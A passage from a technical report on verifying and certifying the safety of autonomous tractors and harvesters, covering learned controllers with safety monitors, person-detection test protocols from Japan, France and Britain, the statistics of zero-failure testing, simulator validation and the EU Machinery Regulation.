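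*Guaranteeing Safety of Learned Perception Modules via Measurement-Robust Control Barrier Functions* (2020) proposed a stricter rule, under which a command must be safe for every position that fits the measurement. This can make the machine too cautious. If a tractor can't tell whether a tree ahead is slightly to the left or right, steering either way could hit it, so the tractor has to stop.

The results on vehicles are encouraging but narrow:

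- *A Real-Time Control Barrier Function-Based Safety Filter for Motion Planning* (2025) reports tests with a deliberately undertrained driving network. It caused an average of 7 to 28.6 collisions per scenario without the filter and none with it. There were only 20 runs of 30 seconds each, so the result is compatible with a collision in up to about 14% of similar runs (at 95% confidence).
- In *Context-Conditioned Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability for Adaptive Safety Filtering* (2026), a professional driver tried to steer a full-size car out of its corridor. Near the boundary, the filter often reversed his steering instead of just reducing it. All the tests took place on dry pavement, and the same abrupt correction could make a tractor slide on wet clay.

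Barrier functions are easier to use when the machine can measure the relevant distance directly. The apple-picking robot in *A Modular Dual-Arm Apple Harvesting Robot with Enhanced Field Performance* (2026) uses them to keep three of its joints within their limits, and the calculation is simple enough to run in the motor control loop.

### A learned controller on a six-tonne machine

The closest test on a machine as heavy as a tractor comes from Tampere, Finland. Heydari Shahna's doctoral thesis, *Robust Deep Learning Control with Guaranteed Performance for Safe and Reliable Robotization* (2025), develops controllers for heavy mobile machinery. *Synthesis of Deep Neural Networks with Safe Robust Adaptive Control* (Heydari Shahna and Mattila, 2025) gives more detail on the part with a learned controller.

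Their machine weighs about 6 tonnes and turns by driving its left and right wheels at different speeds. On each side, an electric motor drives a hydraulic pump, which powers the wheels. A neural network for each side receives the desired wheel speed and sets the speed of the electric motor. Two safety layers compare the desired and measured wheel speeds:

- If the error exceeds about 2 cm/s, the first layer switches from the network to a robust adaptive controller. It never switches back during that session.
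- If the error exceeds a wider limit of roughly 4 to 5 cm/s, the second layer shuts the machine down.

Both limits are looser at the start of a run, while the machine is accelerating.

The researchers trained each network on a million readings taken one millisecond apart, or less than 17 minutes of data. They split the readings randomly into training and test sets, which made the test too easy, as it did for the rice combine's classifier. The driving experiments are therefore better evidence than the networks' test scores.

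| Experiment | Controller | Artificial disturbance | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Circle, 6 m radius | Networks only | None | Error stayed within the 2 cm/s limit after the start |
| Same circle | Adaptive controller only | Motor command raised by 8% | Error stayed within the wider limit |
| S-shaped path | Networks, then adaptive controller | Motor command raised by 15% | The first layer switched controllers, and the machine recovered in about two seconds |

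In the last experiment, the left wheels were moving at only 0.14 to 0.17 m/s around the time of the switch. Raising the command by 15% at that speed would produce an error of about 2.3 cm/s, just above the limit. The experiment shows that the switch works, but it was a mild test of the fallback controller.

The stability proof assumes that the disturbances and the motor's effect on the wheels have finite limits, although the controller doesn't require their values. It also assumes that the desired acceleration is limited and that a higher command always pushes the wheels in the expected direction. Heydari Shahna and Mattila call the result "uniform exponential stability", but their final inequality has the same form as the earlier worst-case bound for the simplified tractor. The starting error dies away, but the bound still includes an error that depends on the disturbance, so it doesn't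 show that the total error reaches zero.

The adaptive controller's command also grows without limit as the error approaches the shutdown threshold, beyond what any real motor can deliver. The researchers acknowledge that a disturbance can exceed what the motors can compensate for, which is why the second layer exists.

The design could suit the wheel drives of a harvester, but the results don't transfer directly to field work:

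- The controllers regulate wheel speed, not position. If the wheels slip by 20%, the monitor can show no error while the machine falls behind or slides off its line.
- The tests involved no implement, changing load or crop, and the speed was far below the 4–10 km/h of the sample requirement.
- The permanent switch is safe but costly. One disturbance in the morning would leave the machine with its less accurate controller for the rest of the session.

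Heydari Shahna also reports tests on snow-covered gravel and a steep, icy slope. These used a different machine, a 6.65-tonne boom lift that an operator drove by joystick. Its robust controller had no neural network. The tests support using robust control on slippery ground, but do not show how the network would behave there. The thesis lists perception, localisation and the reliability needed for certification as further work.

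### Recognising unfamiliar input

The Tampere monitor reacts once the wheel speed is wrong. A detector of unfamiliar input is meant to react earlier, by checking whether the network is receiving data unlike its training data.

The simplest detector checks each value separately. If the training data covered slopes of up to 10%, the detector raises an alarm at 12%. This method misses unusual combinations. Suppose the training data included 20% wheel slip on level ground but only 2% on steep slopes. The detector would raise no alarm at 20% slip on a steep slope, because each value is within the range of the training data. A better detector measures how far the whole set of values is from the nearest training examples.

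Fraunhofer IESE's *Making agriculture sustainable with AI and autonomous systems* describes an "uncertainty wrapper" for farm machines. The wrapper estimates the chance of a particular failure from the quality of the input, such as the lighting, and from how well the situation matches the intended conditions. Outside the operational design domain (ODD), it sets the uncertainty to 100%. The machine can then adjust its behaviour to the risk. It might, for example, drive at 12 km/h if the estimated chance of missing a person is low and at 5 km/h if rain makes it higher. Fraunhofer IESE gives no measurements of how well this works.

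False alarms are also a problem. At ten checks per second, a detector that wrongly rejected 2% of familiar inputs would raise about 7,200 false alarms in a ten-hour day. Stopping the machine only when an alarm persists would avoid stops for brief alarms, but unfamiliar light or soil can keep the alarm on all afternoon.

Detectors of unfamiliar input are useful for noticing when a machine leaves its range of conditions, but they can't confirm that the network's output is right. A network may steer correctly on a soil it has never encountered, and it may miss a person in an image that looks much like its training data.

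### Formal verification of small networks

Tests check individual inputs, whereas formal verification tries to prove a statement about every input in a range. One method calculates the lowest and highest values each part of the network can produce.

For example, a tiny network might calculate a = max(0, x) and b = max(0, x − 1), and output a − b. If x is between 0 and 2, then a is between 0 and 2, and b is between 0 and 1, so the output must lie between −1 and 2. This bound is correct but wider than the true range of 0 to 1, because a and b were bounded separately even though both depend on x. If engineers divide the range of x into 20 equal pieces and check each one, the bound narrows to between 0 and 1.1. They could then prove that the output never exceeds a limit of 1.5, which they could not do with the first bound.

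As with systematic testing, the work grows quickly with the number of inputs, so this method doesn't suit camera images. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) concludes that complete verification of realistic learned systems remains infeasible, and recommends supplementing verification with monitors during operation.

The Tampere networks are much better candidates. Each has one input and, based on its published layer sizes, 1,446 parameters. Engineers could try to prove that a higher desired speed never produces a lower motor command, or that the command for standstill stays close to zero. Such a proof would cover only the network, and showing that the machine stays on its path would also require a reliable model of the wheels and soil.

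### When stopping is unsafe

A monitor also needs a safe state to bring the machine to. Stopping is the obvious choice, but there are situations in which it creates a new danger:

- **Steep slope.** A tractor that can brake at 1 m/s² on level, wet soil can hardly slow down at all on a 10% downhill slope, because gravity cancels nearly all of its braking. Locked wheels also can't steer. The monitor has to limit the speed before the descent, and lowering a cultivator into the soil can add drag.
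- **Dry straw and a hot engine.** Hot exhaust parts can ignite straw beneath or inside the machine, and nobody is on board to put out the fire. If the stop isn't urgent, the machine should drive to bare ground first. It also needs a temperature or smoke alarm that works after it has parked.
- **Track crossing.** A tractor and implement 8 m long need 12 m to clear a track 4 m wide, which takes 4.3 seconds at 10 km/h. If a minor fault occurs halfway across, it is usually safer to finish crossing. The machine should therefore check its sensors, its radio link and the space on the far side before it enters. This matters even more at a railway crossing.
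- **Unloading on the move.** If a combine travelling at 1.5 m/s brakes and the tractor beside it starts braking one second later, the tractor ends up 1.5 m further forward relative to the combine. The auger may then spill grain or hit the cart. The two machines should stop the grain flow and move apart before they slow down.

In most of these cases, the machine should stop for a person in the hazard zone before dealing with the straw or the blocked track.

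Slowing down can also be a fallback. In *Real-time Terrain Analysis for Off-road Autonomous Vehicles* (2025), the safety controller drives at a fixed 1.0 m/s when the ground becomes too rough. Where people can't be kept away from the machine, slowing down would be safe only if the machine could still detect them.

These responses require the fallback controller to have information about slopes, tracks and unloading, and every additional rule makes the controller harder to verify. A reasonable compromise is a short list of fixed responses, with suitable stopping places marked on the field map before work begins. Fraunhofer IESE mentions a simpler arrangement for some sites, a fence whose gate stops all machines when opened, but notes that such measures are often impractical for economic or ecological reasons.

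### Remote supervision and lost communication

A remote supervisor can decide what to do after a stop but, as in the earlier steering example, can rarely react in time to prevent a collision. A slow connection adds further delay. If the video arrives half a second late and the stop command takes another 0.2 seconds to reach the machine, a tractor at 10 km/h travels almost 2 m further before it starts to brake. The machine must therefore detect people and stop without waiting for the supervisor.

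The response to a lost connection should depend on what the supervisor was doing. If the machine needs a person to watch the video, it has to stop as soon as the video fails. If it can detect people and stay in the field by itself, it could finish the pass at reduced speed and wait at the headland. The machine can detect a lost connection by checking for a short signal sent at regular intervals. If it allows two seconds without a signal, it can travel up to 5.6 m unsupervised at 10 km/h, but a shorter limit causes more stops where reception is poor.

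When the connection returns, a "continue" command that the supervisor sent before the interruption could arrive after someone has walked up to the machine. Commands should expire after a short time, and the machine should restart only after it receives a new command and checks its surroundings again.

One person can supervise only a limited number of machines. If each of five tractors needs four minutes of help three times an hour, the supervisor is busy for the entire hour. A problem that affects all five at once, such as a solar storm, would leave most of them waiting, so each machine needs a safe state it can hold for hours.

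### Does a monitor make the controller's robustness irrelevant?

Some engineers might argue that a verified monitor makes the learned controller's own robustness irrelevant to safety. If the monitor replaces every dangerous command and the fallback controller always reaches a safe state, nobody would get hurt whatever the network proposed. The experiments with an undertrained network, reversed steering and a hostile driver all partly support this argument. It is strongest where the monitor has its own reliable measurements, for example when it limits the steering angle or the speed near a mapped boundary.

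The argument fails if the monitor depends on the same learned perception as the controller. For example, a monitor that limits speed according to the distance to the nearest person won't slow the machine for someone 6 m ahead if the detector has missed them. Adding a margin for measurement errors doesn't help. *Safety Under State Uncertainty* (2025) describes robust barrier functions that work with a known limit on the error, but a limit on distance error doesn't account for a person who was never detected.

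Off-road monitors often need perception for other hazards as well. The barrier function in *T-CBF* (2025) uses onboard perception of the terrain and aims to prevent vehicles from rolling over or getting stuck. The barrier function in *Neural Control Barrier Functions for Safe Navigation* (2024) is a neural network. It stopped a drone from hitting trees when the operator tried to crash it, but a learned monitor needs its own evidence of robustness.

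People may also switch off a monitor that intervenes too often. Combine operators switched off Deere's predictive speed control when it handled certain terrain badly. Suppose a network proposes a dangerous command once every 100 hours, and the monitor fails to stop one in 10,000 of them. A dangerous command then gets through once in a million hours. If people disable the monitor for 5% of working time, one gets through about every 2,000 hours, which is 500 times as often.

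A more robust network would output fewer dangerous commands, cause fewer emergency stops on slopes and in dry straw, and give people less reason to disable the monitor. The requirements for a learned controller should therefore limit how often the monitor may intervene in each permitted condition. The machine should also record every intervention and every period when the monitor is disabled, and should not work without a driver during those periods.

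## Testing robustness before deployment

A limit on how often a monitor may intervene is useful only if the manufacturer can check it before selling the machine. Part 4 of ISO 18497 covers such checks, but its main text is short. The most detailed public procedures come from test organisations in Japan, France and Britain.

### The methods in ISO 18497-4

ISO's 2022 draft of Part 4, which is open to read, lists five ways to verify a machine:

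- **Inspection or observation:** looking and listening without special equipment, for example to check that a warning light comes on.
- **Measurement:** comparing a physical value, such as the loudness of an alarm, with a limit.
- **Test:** running the machine or its parts under normal and abnormal conditions. ISO's examples include braking, steering and person detection, endurance runs, and deliberately caused faults.
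- **Simulation:** evaluating the machine virtually, under the conditions and stresses it is likely to meet.
- **Analysis:** studying the design and the results of the other methods, for example with a fault tree, a diagram of how combinations of faults could lead to an accident.

For each requirement in the other three parts, the draft sets a minimum of one or two of these methods. The manufacturer then has to validate the result, which includes judging whether the tests and simulations were appropriate. The main text doesn't specify a number of trials or a success rate.

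Four annexes help engineers design tests, covering the physical properties of objects and people, environmental influences, test objects, and example procedures. The annex on objects and people gives a walking speed of up to 1.6 m/s for adults and lists sources for children's body sizes. All four are informative, so manufacturers don't have to follow them.

The free preview of the edition ISO published in July 2024 shows the same headings for methods, validation and annexes, so the five methods are probably still included, though the wording may have changed. The example procedures fill about 25 pages, compared with about four for the clause on methods and validation.

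### Japan's NARO tests

Japan's National Agriculture and Food Research Organization (NARO) adopted a test for driverless tractors in 2018. In the version that NARO's *Autonomous Agri-machinery Test (tractors)* (2021) describes, the tractor drives at its highest permitted speed over a flat, paved surface towards a stationary cylinder, which is 38 cm across with a narrower section. The cylinder represents a seated person, according to Piovaccari, Franceschetti and colleagues (2025) in *Unmanned Ground Vehicles in Agriculture*.

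Testers place the obstacle on the tractor's centre line and in line with the outer edges of the tractor and implement, and test the tractor forwards and in reverse. To pass, the tractor must give a warning when the obstacle enters the warning zone. When the obstacle enters the hazard zone, the tractor and implement must stop without touching it. The tractor must also stop if it loses contact with the remote control, and must complete a job in a rectangle of at least 50 m by 20 m without leaving it.

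Stopping on the paved test surface is easier than stopping in the field. At 12 km/h, a tractor needs 2.8 m to brake at 2 m/s², but 5.6 m at the 1 m/s² assumed earlier for wet soil. A tractor that stopped 1 m short of the obstacle on pavement would hit it on wet soil, 1.8 m before it could stop. The test also leaves out the 3.5 m that a person could walk towards the tractor in the meantime.

NARO's *ロボット・自動化農機検査の主要な実施方法及び基準* (2024) describes a test for combines that NARO added in August 2024. Testers can use either a cylinder or an adult dummy as the obstacle. Japan Finance Corporation's *ロボットコンバインの安全性に関する検査の主要な実施方法と基準* (2025) explains that the dummy, a type also used in car brake tests, suits combines whose AI cameras distinguish people from objects. Such a camera might ignore the cylinder, so the combine would fail even though it can recognise people. The test takes place on dry pavement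 or in a field without standing crop, so it doesn't cover tall crop, where people are hardest to detect.

NARO designed its criteria as minimum requirements for the technology of the time, according to Japan Finance Corporation's *ロボット農機の安全性確保のための安全性検査の実施方法及び基準* (2019). For some conditions, Japan relies on rules for users instead of tests. *農業機械の自動走行に関する安全性確保ガイドラインの概要*, a summary of the national safety guideline, tells users not to run the machines autonomously when heavy rain makes monitoring difficult.

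### France's ARPA tests

The French research institute INRAE developed the Agricultural Robot Performance Assessment (ARPA) with French robot manufacturers. Piovaccari and colleagues describe four tests:

| Test | Target | Conditions | Requirement |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARPA 1 | ISO's cylinder, straight ahead or to one side | Undisturbed surroundings | Alarm in the warning zone and a stop before contact |
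| ARPA 2 | The same cylinder, at the edge of each zone | Static test in artificial fog and rain | Detect the obstacle |
| ARPA 3 | The edge of the work area | Irregular area with acute and obtuse corners, scaled to the robot | Respect the boundary; one test uses a path that crosses it |
| ARPA 4 | Heated child dummy, standing or lying | Field or orchard rows | Stop before contact |

In ARPA 2, testers first run the fog or rain without the obstacle to check whether the weather alone triggers a detection. In ARPA 4, the dummy lies along the robot's path in one test and across it in another, because its outline differs between the two positions.

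AgrifoodTEF, a European network of test facilities, offers these tests to manufacturers. Its *ARPA 1* says that the protocol is in an annex to ISO 18497-4 and that a laser tracker measures the robot's movement. For *ARPA 4*, testers place the dummies among artificial crop rows at a site in Montoldre, central France.

### Britain's ARRNet tests

ARRNet's procedures of September 2025 have three stages, and a robot must pass each one before it can attempt the next. In the first, which ARRNet's *HRI* (2025) describes, the software has to find people in a supplied set of recordings. In the second, the robot stands still while people and objects appear in front of it, and an observer records what it detects. ARRNet sets no numerical pass mark for this stage, but it requires a detection rate for each scenario as well as the average.

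The robot moves only in the third stage, described in ARRNet's *Safety* (2025). It drives at 0.5 to 1 m/s along a path 10 to 20 m long, on firm, dry ground. The obstacle is a dummy, a trolley or a box, and it may move sideways into the path. The robot must:

- detect the obstacle in at least 95% of trials
- react within 0.5 seconds of detecting it
- leave at least 30 cm of clearance
- never collide.

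The ARRNet test is for small and medium-sized robots with a footprint below 2 m², so it does not cover ordinary tractors and harvesters. It also specifies light levels of 100 to 1,000 lux for camera-based systems. Direct sunlight can reach about 100,000 lux, so this range leaves out most bright days.

Testers must repeat each trial at least five times. With five repeats, a 95% detection rate requires five detections, because four would be only 80%. But five out of five shows only that the true detection rate is at least about 55%, at 95% confidence. Showing a rate of at least 95% with the same confidence would take 59 trials without a miss.

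### Results and the OECD draft

Test results are harder to find than test protocols. AgrifoodTEF's *Qualification of trajectory execution accuracy of crop production robots (outdoor mobility)* describes a path-accuracy test that takes about five days and provides the customer with a detailed report. A farmer who wants to know how far a robot strayed from its path would probably have to ask the manufacturer.

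An international protocol would make results easier to compare. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, already has common codes for testing tractors, and a subgroup is working on farm robots. Turkey chairs the subgroup, with France and Japan as vice-chairs. According to an August 2026 NARO report, OECD subgroups have two years to propose a code, and this one met online nine times between April 2025 and January 2026. The meetings are confidential, so it is unclear whether the proposal will include a separate test for detecting people, as in France, or use one obstacle for everything, as in Japan's tractor test.

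### The industry's criticism of ISO 18497

The industry bodies VDMA and AEF held a workshop on autonomous machines in early 2024. Participants concluded that the specifications in ISO 18497, whose test cases draw on the Japanese and French work, were not enough to bring autonomous machines to market safely. Happich and colleagues still presented this conclusion as current in January 2025, six months after the standard's new edition appeared.

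The workshop led to a working group on sensor tests, with a focus on detecting people. Its members plan to define test objects and test complete systems, including software. They want the result to become at least an ISO technical specification, which ranks below a full standard. None of the ISO projects described earlier is clearly such a specification, although the planned fifth part of ISO 18497 could become one.

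### Covering many conditions

If a manufacturer describes operating conditions with eight attributes, such as light, dust, slope and crop height, and tests four levels of each, there are 4⁸ = 65,536 combinations. Testing them all at one per hour would take about seven and a half years of non-stop work.

Happich and colleagues mention several ways to reduce this number, including orthogonal arrays. An orthogonal array is a test plan in which, for any two attributes, every pair of levels occurs equally often. For example, three attributes with two levels each have eight combinations, but four tests cover every pair:

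| Test | Light | Ground | Person |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Day | Dry | Standing |
| 2 | Day | Wet | Lying |
| 3 | Dusk | Dry | Lying |
| 4 | Dusk | Wet | Standing |

The test plan includes wet ground at dusk, a person lying down at dusk, and a person lying on wet ground, but never all three conditions together. A detector that fails only when someone lies on wet ground at dusk would therefore pass every test.

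For eight attributes with four levels each, an array of 32 tests covers all 448 pairs of levels twice, but it can cover at most half of the 3,584 combinations of three levels. Covering all of those combinations would take more than 64 tests.

A plan like this also misses any attribute that nobody listed and any change from one condition to another. The adaptive steering controller described earlier could stay within its 10 cm limit on a steady slope but exceed it whenever the slope began suddenly. Tests under constant conditions would not reveal this failure, so engineers should include transitions as a separate attribute.

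Some combinations of conditions, such as heavy rain with thick dust, are impossible, and the engineer has to replace them and check that the remaining tests still cover every possible pair. Others are rare, so if the plan requires fog, tall wheat and a steep slope together, the testers may have to wait until the next harvest.

### What zero failures prove

A plan of 32 tests is useful for finding faults, but one success in each is weak evidence of how often the machine would succeed. Testers need many repeats to establish a success rate.

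If a tractor stays within its error limit on 99% of passes, the chance of n passes without a failure is 0.99ⁿ, which falls below 5% at n = 299. A tractor with a lower success rate would be even less likely to complete 299 passes without a failure, so such a run supports a success rate of at least 99%, at 95% confidence. If one pass fails, the tractor needs 473 passes in total to support the same claim.

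If failures occur at a constant rate of λ per hour, the chance of working T hours without one is exp(−λT). Showing with 95% confidence that the rate of dangerous failures is below one per million hours therefore takes about three million hours of operation without such a failure. A fleet of 1,000 tractors, each working 1,000 hours a year, would need about three years to accumulate those hours.

A test that allows no failures often rejects machines that meet the requirement. A tractor that fails on one pass in 200, half the permitted rate, has a 22% chance of completing 299 passes without a failure. To have a 90% chance, it would have to fail on no more than about one pass in 2,800.

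In a steering accuracy test at 10 km/h, a 100 m pass takes 36 seconds, so 299 passes take three hours, not counting turns. Repeating them for each of the 32 combinations in the array would take 96 hours, which is manageable. But the sample requirement is 99% for every permitted combination, and 299 passes for each of 65,536 combinations would take 22 years.

The manufacturer therefore has to argue that the tested combinations represent the untested ones. This is easier for steering, because engineers can concentrate on the worst permitted slope and slip. It is harder for a person detector, which may work in thick fog and in low sun but fail when the sun shines through light fog.

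### Correlated trials and software changes

All these calculations assume independent trials. If testers drive 300 passes in ten days, the 30 passes on each day share much the same soil, weather and sensor calibration. A common approximation divides the number of trials by

1 + (m − 1)·ρ

where m is the number of trials per day and ρ is the correlation between trials on the same day. With m = 30 and ρ = 0.2, the 300 passes are worth only about 44 independent ones. Without a failure, they support a success rate of about 93% instead of 99%.

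Five passes on each of 60 days would be worth about 167 independent passes and support 98%. Spreading passes over more days and fields is therefore better than adding more on the same day. The value of ρ is an assumption here, and it can't be estimated from a test without failures, because such a test doesn't show whether failures cluster.

Software updates reduce the operating hours each version accumulates. If the fleet of 1,000 tractors receives an update every four months, each version accumulates about 333,000 hours. If no dangerous failure occurs in that time, the hours support a rate below one dangerous failure per 111,000 hours, which is nine times the rate the manufacturer wanted to rule out. Hours from older versions still count if engineers can show that the update doesn't affect the safety function. Showing this is easier for a change to the farmer's app than for a retrained neural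 network.

Test organisations also have to decide which changes make a machine a new type. Under NARO's rules of April 2026, a machine becomes a new type if it uses a different kind of person detector or adds AI processing to the detector, but not if the detector's distance or range changes. On that rule alone, a tractor could apparently remain the same type after an update that shortened the distance at which it detects people by 2 m.

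Engineers can rerun tests on recordings for every new version within hours. But if they keep adjusting a network until it passes the same recordings, those recordings effectively become training data, so an independent tester should hold some that the developers never see.

### Simulation and fault injection

Field trials are difficult to repeat exactly. Christiansen (2015), in *Co-modelling of Agricultural Robotic Systems*, explains that weather and earlier work change the soil, so a controller responds differently from one run to the next. If new steering software is 2 cm more accurate on Thursday than the old version was on Tuesday, drier soil may explain the difference. In a simulation, both versions can drive over identical ground. Engineers can also simulate scenarios that would be too dangerous or expensive in a field.

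Developers can test some functions with recordings alone. Christiansen describes the development of a weeding robot in which a remote worker marked the weeds in camera images. Developers could then compare the detections from each new version of the software with those marks. Steering software needs a closed-loop simulation because a recording doesn't show what the sensors would have measured if the tractor had turned left instead of right.

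In a hardware-in-the-loop test, the tractor's real control computer steers a simulated tractor. The simulation sends the computer artificial sensor signals and moves the simulated tractor according to the computer's commands. This can reveal timing problems that don't appear when the software runs on an office computer. For example, engineers can give the control computer a heavy load of camera images to process and check whether its delay approaches the 0.9 seconds at which the simple steering controller becomes unstable at 2 m/s.

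Engineers can also use the same equipment for fault injection, which means causing faults deliberately. They might freeze the satellite position reading, make it drift by 2 cm per second or cut off a wheel sensor. The test needs a pass criterion, such as the tractor stopping before it is 50 cm off its line.

The effect of a fault depends on when it occurs. A frozen position reading that causes only a small error on a straight pass could take the tractor out of the field during a turn beside a ditch. Injecting seven kinds of fault into six sensors at ten points in a job takes 420 runs, or seven hours at one minute each. Engineers should then repeat some of the worst cases on a real tractor.

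### Validating the simulator

Simulated tests are only useful if the simulator predicts what the real machine would do. Engineers can check this in five steps:

1. State what the simulator has to predict, such as the largest steering error on a 10% slope, and how inaccurate the prediction may be.
2. Measure the properties of the tyres, soil and steering separately and enter them into the simulator.
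3. Drive the real tractor several times through manoeuvres that nobody used to tune the simulator.
4. Simulate the same manoeuvres and compare the results, including cases in which the controller fails.
5. Use the simulator only for conditions within the range of these comparisons.

Suppose the real tractor strays up to 12 cm from its planned path, but the simulator predicts a maximum of 9 cm. If the limit is 10 cm, the simulated tractor passes and the real one fails. The engineer could improve the soil model or, if the difference is always about 3 cm, require simulated errors to stay below 7 cm.

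Comparisons between simulated and actual error have to include severe cases. In the fallback-controller tests by Jäger and colleagues, the simulation with wheel slip predicted an error about 30% too low for the longest look-ahead time, the mild case, but more than 70% too low for the shortest, the severe case. An engineer who had checked only the longest look-ahead time would have greatly overestimated the simulator's accuracy for the shortest.

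Engineers should validate simulated camera images by comparing the detector's mistakes on simulated and real images, as well as how the images look. If a detector misses 10% of people in real fog but 3% in simulated fog, the simulated fog is too easy, even if it looks realistic.

### From chambers and dummies to real fields

Fog chambers and dummies are also a kind of simulation, so engineers have to ask how well the results carry over to fieldwork. For example, passing both ARPA 2 and ARPA 4 doesn't show that a robot can detect a child lying in a foggy field. ARPA 2 uses fog with the cylinder rather than a human shape, and Piovaccari and colleagues mention no artificial fog or rain in ARPA 4. Even a basic orthogonal array would include a test that pairs a human shape with fog.

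The test materials can also differ from real conditions:

- Artificial fog may have droplets of a different size from natural fog, which changes how it scatters light.
- Artificial crop rows don't necessarily move in the wind or hold water as real plants do.
- A heated dummy may be easier for a thermal camera to detect than a person in cold, wet clothes.

None of the Japanese, French and British protocols described here lists dust as a test condition, although it is among the most common problems in tillage and harvesting.

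Failing one of these tests is strong evidence that a machine is not robust. If it misses a heated dummy in clear air, it is unlikely to do better in wet wheat. Passing is much weaker evidence of robustness, because the field can add difficulties that the test left out.

Engineers can measure part of this difference between dummies and people. ARRNet's second stage allows both in front of a stationary robot, so testers could compare the distances at which the robot detects them under the same conditions. If it detected dummies at 14 m on average and people at 12 m, the dummies would be too easy to detect. The manufacturer still could not set a safe speed from the average alone. If the robot detected one person in 20 only at 8 m, the manufacturer would have to base the speed on 8 m or less.

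Tests in a real crop are still necessary. A combine with a driver on board who can brake could approach dummies hidden in standing wheat, in the dust it raises. Suppose the harvest provides 20 suitable days, with 15 approaches on each. With the same correlation of 0.2 as before, these 300 approaches provide as much evidence as about 79 independent ones. A season without a miss would therefore support a detection rate of only about 96%, far below the 9,999 in 10,000 calculated earlier for a person detector at performance level d.

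## Certification and law

Besides gathering evidence from tests, a manufacturer must declare in writing that a driverless harvester meets the law before selling it in the European Union. From 20 January 2027, the main law is *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), known as the Machinery Regulation, which replaces a directive from 2006. Some documents, including the European Parliament's *Regulation on machinery products* (2023), give the original date of 14 January, which the EU corrected shortly after publishing the text.

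### Who declares what before sale

The manufacturer defines the machine's limits, including its intended use and reasonably foreseeable misuse. It then identifies the hazards, reduces the risks and assesses whether the machine meets the Regulation's essential health and safety requirements. For most machines, the manufacturer may do this assessment itself. Others need a notified body, an independent organisation that an EU state has appointed to assess products before sale. In either case, the manufacturer signs an EU declaration of conformity, which makes it responsible for compliance, and puts the CE marking on the machine.

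A farm that builds a robot for its own use has the same duties as any other manufacturer. A company that supplies only part of a machine, such as a driverless chassis that cannot work until someone adds tools, signs a declaration of incorporation. The company that finishes the machine then signs the declaration for the complete machine.

The requirements contain no detection rates or steering tolerances. The closest they come to robustness is a rule that self-propelled machines must slow down and stop safely under all the "load, speed, ground and gradient conditions allowed for". The manufacturer therefore chooses the range of conditions, but the requirements also apply in foreseeable abnormal situations, which limits this choice. For instance, a manufacturer would struggle to defend excluding people 2 m or taller, as in the earlier example.

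Some objectives, such as detecting every person lying in tall wheat, may be out of reach with current technology. In that case, the design has to come as close to them as possible.

### Rules for autonomous mobile machinery

The Regulation has specific rules for autonomous mobile machinery, which performs its essential safety functions without an operator's constant involvement:

- **Keeping people safe.** The machine must work in an enclosed zone with protection around its edge, or detect people, domestic animals and other obstacles, or both. Few fields have such an enclosure, so most machines will need detection. The test protocols described earlier use cylinders, boxes and human dummies, so a manufacturer needs additional evidence for a dog or a calf.
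- **Safety functions on board.** The machine must perform its safety functions by itself, even when a supervisor gives it orders from a distance.
- **Steering faults.** A failure of the steering system must not affect safety.
- **Supervision.** Where relevant, the machine must have a supervisory function that gives the supervisor an accurate view of its work and warns of danger. The supervisor doesn't have to watch all the time, but the machine must be unable to operate if the function is inactive.

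The supervisor may use the supervisory function only to stop the machine, start it or move it to a safe position. The machine may allow these actions only when its protective devices work and the supervisor can see the working area, directly or through a camera. If mud blocks the person detector, someone therefore has to walk to the machine. Taken literally, the rule would also prevent a supervisor who had lost the video feed from sending a stop command, which lawmakers can't have intended.

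The Regulation doesn't specify how long a connection can be down before the supervisory function counts as inactive. A gap of two seconds is probably acceptable, because supervision need not be permanent. A machine that loses its connection and finishes a long pass on its own, as suggested in the section on monitors, might break the rule.

### Control systems, corruption and learning

Control systems must withstand operating stresses and outside influences, including foreseeable attacks that could create a hazard. Jamming or spoofing of satellite signals would probably count as such an attack. Hardware faults and errors in the software's logic must not lead to hazardous situations. An engineer has to turn this requirement into a probability before anyone can test it, as with ISO's requirement to prevent missed detections.

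The rules on protection against corruption cover accidental and deliberate changes. The manufacturer must identify and protect safety-critical software and data. The machine must be able to show which safety software is installed and must record evidence of any intervention, such as a farmer or dealer loading software that makes the person detector less sensitive.

Further requirements apply to machines whose learned behaviour counts as "self-evolving". The manufacturer's risk assessment must include the hazards it can foresee, at the time of sale, from the behaviour's intended evolution over the machine's life. The machine must stay within its defined task and movement space, and people must be able to correct it at all times. Neither the machine nor an operator may change settings in a way that could cause a hazard, even while the machine is learning. A steering network that adapts within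 a fixed 1° limit might satisfy this rule, but a person detector that raises its own threshold after each false alarm would violate it.

The machine must also be able to record data on its safety-related decisions and keep the data for one year. A detector that checks ten images a second makes 36 million decisions in 1,000 hours. At an assumed 100 bytes per decision, the record would take up 3.6 GB, but it would show "no person" whenever the detector missed someone. Storing ten images a second from each of 16 cameras, at 100 kB per image, would reveal such misses but take up about 58 TB. The Regulation doesn't specify whether the record has to include images.

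### Tractors and type-approval

The Machinery Regulation applies in full to combines but not to most tractors. It excludes tractors covered by Regulation 167/2013, the EU's type-approval law for farm vehicles, and systems and equipment designed for them that the same law covers. In type-approval, a national authority approves a tractor type before sale, and the manufacturer certifies that each tractor it builds matches that type. The Machinery Regulation still covers machinery mounted on the tractor and attached implements, so a driverless tractor with a cultivator can fall under both laws.

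The Machinery Regulation's exclusion for tractors could leave a gap in the rules for autonomous models. Unlike the exclusion for aircraft equipment, it applies whether or not the sector's own law covers the relevant safety requirements. On a literal reading, a type-approved tractor with an autonomous mode is exempt from the Regulation's rules on supervision and person detection, even though lawmakers wrote the type-approval rules with a driver in mind. The manufacturer would have to agree with the approval authority on what evidence the autonomous mode needs.

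A small, slow field robot may fall under the Machinery Regulation, because type-approval law defines a tractor as a vehicle with a design speed of at least 6 km/h. Manufacturers of add-on autonomy kits have the most difficulty determining which law applies, because the regulation's exclusion covers only equipment that itself falls under type-approval law.

Combines that travel on public roads must meet a second law, Regulation 2025/14, which covers the approval of mobile machinery for road use. In April 2026 the Commission was still drafting the regulation's technical details.

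### When a manufacturer needs a notified body

Annex I of the Machinery Regulation lists the products that may need assessment by a notified body. Products in Part A always need it. Manufacturers of products in Part B may do the assessment themselves if they follow harmonised standards that cover all the relevant requirements. A harmonised standard is a European standard written at the Commission's request. Once the Commission has published the standard's reference in the EU's Official Journal, a product that follows the standard is presumed to meet the requirements it covers.

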